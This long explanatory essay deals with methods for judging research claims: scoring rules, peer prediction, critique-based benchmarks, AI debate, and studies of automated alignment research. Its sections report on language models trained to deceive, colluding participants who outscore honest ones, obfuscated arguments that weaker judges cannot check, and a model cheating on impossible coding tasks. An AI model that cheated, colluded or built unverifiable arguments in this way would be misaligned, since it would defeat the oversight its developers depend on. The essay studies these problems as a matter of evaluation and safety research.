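The team that used word count to measure explanation quality would have measured only length even if it had registered its prediction, frozen its code and followed the plan exactly.

Cochran and colleagues used a better measure, but it was too coarse for their question. They tested whether giving a transcription model names and local terms in its prompt would improve transcripts of old interviews. Their registered main measure was word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. With GPT-4o's transcription model, the prompt changed this rate by a median of 0.6 percentage points in the wrong direction, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.0, and the results supported none of the four registered hypotheses.

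When Cochran and colleagues later looked only at the complete names and phrases listed in the prompt, they found a small improvement. Such phrases make up too little of an interview to change the overall error rate much. If they were 1% of the words, cutting their error rate from 40% to 20% would lower the overall rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Registering the analysis ensured that the null result was reported honestly, but it couldn't show that the names needed a separate measure.

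A team can reduce this risk by registering a check on the instrument, with a pass mark and a consequence for failing. The kappa of 0.60 in IatroBench was a check of this kind. The benchmark needed one because its two judges often disagreed. Both judges scored 551 replies in which Claude Opus found some harmful omission, and Gemini 3 Flash gave 477 of them a score of zero. Registering the check determined whose scores would count, but it couldn't show which judge was right. The physicians and Claude Opus, the main scorer, had only seven replies in common. On those, Claude Opus's scores averaged 1.43, and the two physicians' scores averaged 0.14 and 0.

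## Using predictions, mutual scoring and criticism to test judgements

Suppose an experienced loan officer says that method B will help the bank, and nobody can check this today. A registered plan stops the team from changing its analysis to fit a preferred answer, but it can't show whether the officer is right. To test the officer's judgement, the team can wait to see whether a predicted outcome occurs, compare the judgement with other people's under rules that reward honesty, or invite critics to find a specific error in it.

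### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures how far a forecast probability was from what happened. If a forecaster reports the probability r, the score is (r − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the officer believes there is a 0.7 chance that B will win the team's next study. Her expected loss is:

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r²

If she reports 0.7, her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 1.0 to sound confident, it rises to 0.30, and if she reports 0.5 to play safe, it is 0.25. Her expected loss for any report r is 0.21 + (r − 0.7)², so it increases as she moves further from what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score. Scoring her by the absolute difference between r and y would not be proper, because an honest 0.7 would have an expected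 loss of 0.42 and a false 1.0 only 0.30.

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report her beliefs honestly, but those beliefs can still be wrong. If events she rates at 0.7 happen only 40% of the time, her average squared error is 0.33, and she would do better by always saying 0.5.

It takes many forecasts to tell which of two forecasters is better. Suppose one officer always says 0.7, another always says 0.9, and the events happen 70% of the time. The second officer's Brier score is worse by only 0.04 on average, and it is better on seven events out of ten. The team would need about 165 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A prize for the single best forecaster would also undermine the incentive to forecast honestly, since bold forecasts are more likely to finish first by luck.

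### Turning "better" into forecasts

To score the claim that B is better, the team has to replace it with predictions about events that will or won't happen by a set date.

| Claim | Forecast | What the forecast leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| B is more useful | In the registered study, officers with B will predict at least 10 points more of the model's decisions than officers with A. | Any benefit outside that task |
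| B will help the bank | Next year, branches assigned to B will reverse a smaller share of their refusals than branches assigned to A. | Wrong refusals that nobody appeals |
| B is clearer | In March, 50 randomly chosen applicants will pick B's explanation in more than 60% of pairs. | Whether the explanations are accurate |

Each forecast also needs a data source and a person who will decide unclear cases. If the bank adopts B everywhere, nobody can score forecasts about how A would have done, so scoring the second forecast requires assigning branches at random. Managers who hear that B should reduce reversals might discourage appeals, which would make the forecast come true for the wrong reason.

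The third forecast has a different weakness, which is that it rewards people for predicting the applicants' judgements, including their mistakes. An expert who thinks B is misleading but knows that applicants will prefer it should forecast a win for B. None of the three forecasts covers faithfulness, and someone still has to decide how much each should count towards "better".

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

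Proper scoring requires an outcome to score against. *Collective Revelation* describes how, under certain assumptions, predictions about other people's answers can replace that outcome, even for questions such as whether someone prefers red or white wine. People running such a survey never have to learn the truth, which Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* counts as a big advantage over prediction markets.

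The best-known method is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also estimate what share of people will give each answer. An answer then earns:

log (share who gave the answer / geometric mean of the shares that people predicted)

Suppose the team asks 100 officers whether they have ever approved a recommendation without reading the explanation. Thirty say yes, and each guess that 40% of officers will say yes. The 70 who say no each guess 15%. The geometric mean of all the guesses is 0.40^0.3 × 0.15^0.7 = 0.20, so the score for "yes" is ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.40. The same calculation for "no" gives ln(0.70 / 0.77) = −0.09. "Yes" scores higher, although most officers said no, because it was more common than the officers collectively predicted.

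This doesn't mean that the officers who said no were lying. The method relies on what each officer expects before seeing the scores. An officer who skips explanations takes her own habit as evidence that others do it too. She expects officers who always read them to underestimate how common skipping is, so she expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. An officer who always reads them expects the same of "no", for the same reason. Each therefore has the best chance of a high score by answering truthfully, although only one answer turns out to be surprisingly common. (The full method also scores the predictions, to reward careful guesses.)

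Prelec's proof assumes that people start with the same beliefs, update them perfectly based on their own answer, and belong to a large sample. It shows only that honesty is the best response when everyone else is honest, and other equilibria exist. Weaver and Prelec (2013) concede in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that real surveys are unlikely to meet these assumptions, so they tested whether the method works anyway.

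In one experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised, 24 of which did not exist. Some participants could win $25 if their truth-serum scores were in the top third, while the others could win it by chance. Within each of these groups, some also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Both truth-serum groups, including the one paid per item, claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the chance group that was not paid per item, and about as many real ones.

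The researchers had told these participants that the method rewards honesty and came from an MIT professor, so some may have responded to the description rather than the scores. But in another of their experiments, people who received truth-serum payments without any explanation also claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. This is good evidence that the method can reduce careless and exaggerated answers, but not that honest answers are correct, because the invented items tested only whether people would claim to know something they didn't.

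### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a related idea, peer prediction, to AI models that may know more than the people who evaluate them. The paper's slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, introduce the idea with a puzzle. If a circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3, how many times does it rotate? The answer is 4, because going round the larger circle adds a turn, but most people say 3, the ratio of the radii. The problem appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance exam, and the person who set it got it wrong.

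Suppose Alice answers 4 and predicts that Bob will say 3, while Bob answers 3 and predicts that Alice will also say 3. Only Alice's prediction is correct. Someone who can't solve the puzzle could reasonably conclude that Alice knows more, because people who recognize a mistake can often predict who will make it.

This simple version assumes that Alice and Bob are honest. If they earned rewards for predicting each other and for being hard to predict, as Qiu and colleagues point out, they could predict honestly and answer the puzzle at random. The published method therefore asks the participants only for answers and has another model, called the expert, make the predictions. One participant's answer, the source, earns a score for how much it helps the expert predict another's answer, the target:

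log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 20% to 60%, it scores log(0.6 / 0.2) = 1.10. An irrelevant answer leaves the probability at 20% and scores 0. A misleading answer that lowers it to 10% scores −0.69.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. They also prove an approximate version for people or models with different starting beliefs, provided there are many participants and experts drawn from the same population.

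In their main experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it towards answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It worked better than training on the verdicts of an automated judge about fifty times the expert's size. In separate tests, automated judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

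The advantage seems to depend on having a weak expert. Peer-prediction scores had a correlation of at most 0.19 with whether individual answers were correct, and that was with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, whereas an automated judge of the same size reached 0.24. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but the comparison suggests using a capable judge if one is available.

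The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that starting beliefs differ more outside science. If so, peer prediction will be least reliable for contested qualities such as the clarity of an explanation.

### Collusion, empty agreement and shared error

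Paying people to agree would encourage them all to give the same answer without thinking. Both methods give some protection against this. If every officer says "yes" and predicts that everyone will, the truth serum pays log(1 / 1) = 0. Under peer prediction, an answer that the expert already expected also earns nothing.

A coordinated lie is harder to stop. Suppose two participants agree to answer 7 to the circle puzzle. The expert initially gives 7 a probability of 1%, but raises it to 30% for one participant after seeing the other answer 7. Each liar earns log(30) = 3.4, about three times the honest source's 1.10. Qiu and colleagues found a similar problem in groups of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants outscored honest ones when they made up at least half of the group. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when the group was evenly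 split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The proofs cover only participants who lie on their own, and the researchers regard collusion as unsolved.

Original information can also go unrewarded. If Alice knows something that nobody else knows, it won't help the expert predict anyone, so she has no incentive to report it. The slides recommend using a large, diverse group, so that she can never be sure she is the only one who knows, but describe this as more of a heuristic than a solution.

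Neither method removes an error that everyone shares, and averaging doesn't either. Officers who all mistake fluent prose for faithfulness will still score well. Choosing the surprisingly common answer can recover the view of a minority who are right and expect to be outvoted, like the people who answer 4, but it can't help when nobody has noticed the mistake.

### Asking critics for a specific error

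A critic can notice what all the raters missed, but that helps only if someone can tell whether the critic is right. This is easier when the critic has to point to one specific mistake. Checking whether line 12 of a proof follows from line 11 may take minutes, even if checking all 50 pages might take weeks.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, use this difference to compare AI models on mathematics without an answer key. They call the method Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. An answer counts as correct unless a critic makes a specific claim of error that survives checking:

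1. One model writes a question and its own answer. Every other model may attack either of them, and a single successful attack removes the question.
2. Another model answers the question.
3. The question's author accepts this answer or names a fault in it, such as a counterexample or a missing step that makes the answer impossible to check.
4. The two models can argue for up to five turns each. The remaining models then vote, and people decide if the vote isn't unanimous.

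The researchers ran this with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics, which gave 352 questions and 2,464 possible answers. After the first step, 271 questions and 1,897 possible answers remained. The models produced 1,819 answers. Each question's author accepted or challenged the answers to it, with 1,201 accepted and 618 challenged in total. The judges unanimously upheld 566 of the challenges and rejected 10, which left only about 40 for people to decide.

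A statistical model then rated the eight systems by which answers survived, as Chatbot Arena does with votes. The ratings correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three ordinary mathematics competitions. They also predicted results on held-out questions with a Brier score of 0.061, compared with 0.229 (0.646 × 0.354) for always forecasting the overall success rate of 64.6%. The order of the models is therefore probably about right, though any sensible test would rank GPT-5.2 above GPT-3.5.

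An answer that nobody has proved wrong can still be wrong. Marro and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, compare 3,779 pairs of such answers, with both answers in a pair addressing the same question. It found that the answers in 160 pairs (4.2%) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% when both answers came from the four strongest models. This test would miss pairs in which both answers were wrong but agreed.

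The researchers also report that weak models can replace people as the final judges with almost no effect on the rankings. But people decided so few of the challenges that replacing them could hardly have changed the order. Agreement between judges is also easy, because the judges and people together upheld about 96% of the challenges. A judge that upheld every challenge without reading it would have matched those decisions about 96% of the time. A better test would include many more unfounded challenges.

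The method only works when critics can demonstrate a reviewer's mistakes. If a reviewer claims that deleting the words B highlighted always lowers the refusal score, a critic can disprove it by producing one application where the score doesn't fall. A critic who disputes the claim that B is respectful can quote a sentence, but two people may read it and still disagree. Marro and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and warn against using it where errors can't be demonstrated.

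### Auditing the answer key

Criticism can also improve an answer key that experts have already written. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) treat ground truth as the current result of an auditing process, which anyone with better evidence can challenge. In this process, called Audit-then-Score, an AI system that disagrees with a label must submit its own label and evidence. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasons behind the existing label and keeps the label with better support. The system receives a score only after the auditor has decided.

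The researchers tested this on long research reports written by AI systems. Specialists with PhD-level training judged whether claims from reports in their own fields were supported by the scientific literature. Among these claims, the researchers hid 143 whose correct verdicts they knew, including 120 in which they had inserted an error. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They then audited challenges from three increasingly capable AI systems, and their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%.

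The percentages reported for the first audit correspond to these numbers of hidden claims:

| Specialist's first label | AI system's label | Right after the audit | Wrong after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

The challenges corrected 32 labels and made 4 correct ones wrong, so the specialists were not simply deferring to the system. But none of the 16 claims that both the specialists and the system had got wrong were corrected, because an audit that starts with a disagreement can't find a mistake that both sides share. Accuracy rose further only with later, stronger challengers.

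The rise from 60.8% to 90.9% should also be compared with the 84% that someone would have scored by rejecting every claim, since 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained an inserted error. Part of the improvement could therefore come from specialists becoming more suspicious, which would help less on ordinary claims, most of which were supported. Some of it may also come from taking a second look.

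The three rounds of auditing took less time than the original labelling, about a third of the specialists' total, because they examined 361, 247 and then 182 claims, compared with 621 at the start. Auditing a random three quarters of the disagreements would have given nearly the same final accuracy, 89.5%.

The answer key may drift towards the systems that challenge it. Two of the three challengers were versions of the researchers' own fact-checker, DeepFact-Eval. It then came first on the finished benchmark with 83.4%, against 69.1% for the best rival. The specialists had to approve every change, and DeepFact-Eval also did well on other benchmarks, so its lead may be real. But a rival whose objections never reached the auditors had less chance to correct the key. Huang and colleagues plan to bring experts back whenever accumulated changes exceed 5% of the labels. Teams that use this method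 should also publish each version of the key and invite challenges from systems they didn't build.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who knows less than either. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, because a false answer must depend on a false step that the opponent can point out.

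Two studies from 2024 gave this some support. Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one, and language model judges improved from 48% to 76%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks and found that it worked better than a single adviser who had been told which answer to defend. It was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't. On tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information, the results were mixed.

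These models are now old. Hiding a story from the judge is also an easy test, because the debaters could settle a dispute by quoting passages. A judge who lacks skill rather than information may not understand the decisive point even after hearing it. Newer results from Marro and colleagues suggest that weak models can recognise an error once someone has pointed it out, but nearly all the accusations in that study were true.

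A false argument can win if the judge rewards confidence, fluency or length, as automated judges often do. A debater can also mislead with true statements, for instance by citing only the three applications on which B did best. If the other debater answers badly, the judge may mistake skill at arguing for evidence of being right.

Flaws are also hard to find in long arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The argument then has only a 37% chance of being sound (0.99^100), yet no critic can point to a step that looks doubtful. If exactly one step is wrong and the judge checks ten at random, the judge will miss it 90% of the time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw is, and an honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but also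 be unable to find the flaw.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which an honest debater can win using little more computation than the opponent. Their proof assumes that small errors in the estimated probabilities of individual steps do not change the answer much. Marro and colleagues use a cruder defence, letting a critic win by showing that an answer is too unclear to check. This discourages padding but can also penalise a correct answer that leaves out steps.

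### Rivals who agree on the test

Critics often attack a study after seeing its results, when they can usually find a flaw. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories help design the study and state beforehand which results would count against their own theory. This is a form of pre-registration in which the most likely critics have already approved the plan.

In a large example published in *Nature* in 2025, the Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of what happens in the brain when someone consciously sees something. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of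 the brain, plays a central role.

Supporters of both theories and researchers who favoured neither agreed on the design and the predictions. The consortium then showed 256 people images such as faces and letters for different lengths of time, and recorded their brain activity by three methods.

| | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction that did well | Activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the image does | Areas at the front contain information about what the person sees |
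| Prediction that failed | Areas at the back stay synchronised with one another while the image is visible | The front shows a new burst of activity when the image disappears |

The front of the brain also contained little information about some features of the images, which was a further problem for the workspace theory.

Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of the workspace theory questioned whether people had paid attention to the moment an image disappeared. If they hadn't, there might have been nothing new to broadcast. Supporters of integrated information theory questioned whether the recordings covered enough of the back of the brain to detect the missing synchrony. Both replies could be correct, but they would have been more convincing if the supporters had made them before seeing the results.

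Outsiders disputed whether the study had tested the theories at all. After the consortium presented early results in 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiments had tested predictions made by particular supporters, which did not follow from the theory's central claims. If a prediction doesn't follow from a theory, its result is weak evidence for or against the theory. Researchers can therefore agree on which predictions to test without settling how closely each one is tied to its theory.

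The loan team could run a smaller version with the inventors of method A. Before the study, each side would write down a result that would make it withdraw its main claim, and explain why its claim implies the opposite result. Each would also list the excuses it might use if it lost, such as that the officers were too tired or the applications were too easy. They could then add a check for each excuse, such as a limit on session length or a minimum error rate for officers working without explanations. A side that lost could still invent a new excuse, but readers would see that it wasn't on the list.

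## Weighing the evidence of a finished study

Suppose the loan team's final report claims that method B explains refusals better than method A, and lists twenty results that all favour B. A reviewer who has to decide how much to believe can ask five questions, in this order:

1. What exactly is claimed? The results may show only that officers predict more of the model's decisions with B's explanations. The reviewer should then assess that claim and ignore the word "better".
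2. Which link rests on judgement? Anyone can count correct predictions, but someone had to decide that predicting decisions on altered applications is a fair test of understanding the model.
3. What result would have refuted the claim? A pre-registration should state this. If there isn't one, the reviewer can ask whether a useless method would have passed the same tests.
4. Who could repeat the study? Another bank could if the team published its code, instructions and explanations. Nobody outside the bank can if the loan model is secret.
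5. Which checks share an assumption? If the same automated judge produced fifteen of the twenty results, one fault in the judge could explain all fifteen.

Reviewers can easily skip the last question, because a long list of supporting results looks convincing.

### How twenty results can count as three

The twenty results may share an error, for instance because they all used the same judge or the same applications, and averaging them won't remove it, just as it doesn't remove a bias that all raters share. If n results have the same variance σ² and the errors of any two have correlation r, then:

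variance of the average = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of n independent results has variance σ²/n. The correlated results are therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The design effect applies to whole results as well as to one officer's answers. Twenty results with a correlation of 0.3 count as 20 / 6.7, or about three independent results.

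| Correlation between errors | Effective number of 20 results | Effective number of 1,000 results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so the team gains almost nothing by adding more results of the same kind. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found more generally that the value of each extra source of information can fall very quickly.

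Suppose the twenty results put B ahead by 5 points on average, and each has a standard error of 10 points. If they are independent, the 95% interval for B's advantage runs from 0.6 to 9.4 points. If each pair of results has a correlation of 0.3, it runs from −6.3 to 16.3, and the report no longer shows that B is ahead.

The reviewer usually can't calculate r from the report, because a shared error moves all twenty results by the same amount without changing the differences between them. The team can learn more by changing what the results share, such as by repeating some with a different judge, but it can't vary every assumption. Someone therefore has to estimate r, and people need help to do this well. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports experiments in which experience with the variables and training in an estimation method somewhat improved people's estimates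 of correlations, and averaging estimates from several methods could also help.

Reporting a range is safer. If the reviewer thinks r is between 0.1 and 0.5, the twenty results are worth between two and seven independent ones. The formula also assumes that every pair is equally correlated, which is rarely true. A simpler check is to suppose one shared assumption is false and count the results that remain. If fifteen results depend on the judge and the judge is unreliable, only the other five support the claim.

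### An argument about errors that reviewers miss

Some AI developers hope that AI agents will take over much of alignment research, with each generation helping to establish that the next is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The paper reports no experiment.

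The paper concerns "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is judging from a model's score on an honesty test how it will behave after release. Developers can't check the answer by putting a powerful model where it could do serious harm and watching what it does.

They describe two kinds of failure. In an output-level failure, a single piece of research reaches a wrong conclusion and nobody notices. In an aggregation-level failure, each piece is correct on its own, but people combine the pieces wrongly. Their example is ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). All ten might rely on the same theory of how models behave.

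Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the model is scheming, and each of ten papers halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory they share is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence either way. The probability is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, which is fifty times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory couldn't bring it below 5% unless they made the theory more credible.

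Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training agents to win human approval makes their errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training on the reviewers' feedback might remove 75 of those 80 but none of the 20 they miss. Reviewers would then find only five errors in the trained agent's work and conclude that it is nearly clean, although it still contains 20 that they can't see. Training hasn't added any hidden errors in this example, but reviewers now have less reason to suspect them. Training could also add hidden errors if reviewers reward convincing mistakes.

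The researchers give other reasons to expect trouble. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their errors may be more correlated than those of different people. Agents can also produce more research than people can check carefully, and some of their arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

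The premise that people misjudge such research is plausible. Bowkis and colleagues cite physicists' long belief in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. But experiments eventually corrected that belief, so the example also shows how a field recovers from bad judgement. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment researchers may not get a second chance, because a developer could release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error. This reply is strong for failures that would be catastrophic the first time, but weaker for milder ones that developers can observe and fix.

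There is less evidence that agents' errors will be harder to find than people's. The paper cites figures from developers, including that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. These figures show that agents make serious errors, but they only cover errors that somebody caught, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many are currently easy to catch. The claim about hidden errors is therefore mainly a prediction. Researchers could test part of it with a known-answer test that the paper proposes, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them. To compare agents with people, they would also need a collection of papers containing people's errors.

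Errors by automated judges provide some evidence for the premise about correlation, since repeated calls to the same model produce many of the same errors. But human researchers also share training, methods and fashions, and the paper doesn't measure which group's errors overlap more.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two main remedies and find problems with both. One is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a better test. But the easier task is a proxy, and validating the proxy requires judging the new test, which is the original problem.

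The other remedy is to divide a difficult judgement into easier ones, as in debate. This helps if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but some parts will still be hard, such as how relevant an experiment is to a new model. The answers also have to be recombined, and existing methods don't handle correlated probabilities well. The researchers suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. These studies would be scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to check, but if the original conclusions share an error, the new studies would score well by reproducing it.

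### Automated researchers with a score to improve

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a project at Anthropic that avoided most of these difficulties by choosing tasks with measurable results. It gives three reasons for the choice: public benchmarks already exist for many alignment failures, researchers' time limits progress on them, and the work is comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested on a benchmark instead of judged by a fallible person. The last reason is only partly right. The benchmarks themselves depended on human judgement, since people chose them before the agents started work, after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each. Language models also do some of the scoring.

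The researchers ran teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, and each team worked on one failure. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. To calculate the score, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, and one that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. The final test was a benchmark that the agents never saw.

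| Failure | Gap closed by the best method | What the held-out benchmark tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures that set rewards against ethics |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | An unfamiliar kind of disguise |
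| Social bias | 60% | Stories about two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Cases under European data protection law |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unfamiliar text adventures |
| Hallucination (claims the source doesn't support) | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | False premises and repeated pushback |

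The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks. The researchers also tested a leading method for each failure on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. They also used Petri, an automated audit in which a language model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and judges the responses. The trained models did better in almost every comparison.

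The results of these tests could have contradicted the claim. In a separate run, the researchers scored agents on only one prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the held-out one, but only 2.0% on another and −11.9% on a fourth, where it made the model worse. A method can pass the held-out test and still fail on other benchmarks for the same problem, so passing is weaker evidence than it appears.

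Outsiders can repeat much of the work because the code, the benchmarks and the small models are public. They would have more trouble repeating another experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap on Petri, while the released model closed 72%. But the agent had also used Petri to choose among its attempts, so this score is less independent than the audits of the small models.

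Many of the supporting results share assumptions. For each failure, the best method has two held-out results, one for each size of model, and six Petri results, from conversations of three lengths with each model. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, these eight results provide less evidence than two independent results would. Nobody has measured the correlation, but it is probably substantial, because the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran and judged all the audits of the ten small-model methods and their larger counterparts. Chen and colleagues also deliberately chose held-out tests that target the same mechanism as the training benchmarks. For deception, that mechanism is lying under pressure, so a model that has learned not to do this might still lie when instructed to.

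The claim that the methods preserve general ability needs a similar qualification. The researchers rejected a method only if a test of mathematics, knowledge or instruction-following showed a statistically clear drop, which for instruction-following meant roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. Some of the methods used the same starting model and all were tested on the same prompts, so ten falls by chance would be more likely than that, but a real decline is still much more likely than none. The paper's abstract describes general capability as preserved, while Chen and colleagues write "largely preserving" in the web version.

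For a human comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But people submitted their ideas without seeing the scores, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Some human ideas scored zero because they failed the ability tests, and the people who submitted them couldn't fix them. The paper says this isn't a direct comparison. The result shows that a long search with feedback beats a single attempt without it, which would probably also be true if people did the searching.

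The scores show that agents can find training methods that improve small models on several tests of the same behaviour. They don't directly show whether the models would behave better in real use, whether the improvement would survive more training, or whether agents could fix a failure that has no benchmark.

### When the original authors judge the work

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on questions with no score to improve. The two questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The agents had six days and $3,000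 of model use to write a paper on each question, and researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

The agents handled all the engineering, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a reject and a strong reject. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no internal signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also noted that the agent's detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

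Expert review raised problems here that a benchmark could have missed. The detector beat two existing methods on the artificial data, so a benchmark made only from such data would have counted it as a success. The overall score of 1 is Nguyen's judgement, but his objections are specific enough for other people to check.

The reviewers weren't neutral, however. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents' own automated reviews raised many of the same faults, which is one reason to trust the rejections anyway. But those reviews never recommended acceptance, so they might have rejected a good paper too. Giving the automated reviewer the original human papers would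 help show whether it can tell good papers from bad ones. To test the human reviewers for bias, the team could ask other experts to assess both versions without knowing who wrote which.

Two rejections are also weak evidence of how often agents would fail. If agents succeeded on half of such questions, they would still fail both of two randomly chosen questions a quarter of the time. By the usual 5% standard, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. The researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw similar faults. This makes it less likely that one model or program caused the faults, but it didn't add a third question.

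The logs are more informative than the number of rejections because they show how the agents failed. Both agents dropped their ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of starting again. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that the papers would earn at least a weak accept, so the rejections were no great surprise. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

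The two studies are compatible. The Anthropic agents received a score after every attempt, while the other agents had to decide what counted as a good answer. That difference may explain why one group did so much better, but the tasks, time limits and standards of success also differed. A fairer test would give two groups of agents the same question and budget, show only one group a benchmark score, and have experts judge the papers without knowing which group wrote each one.
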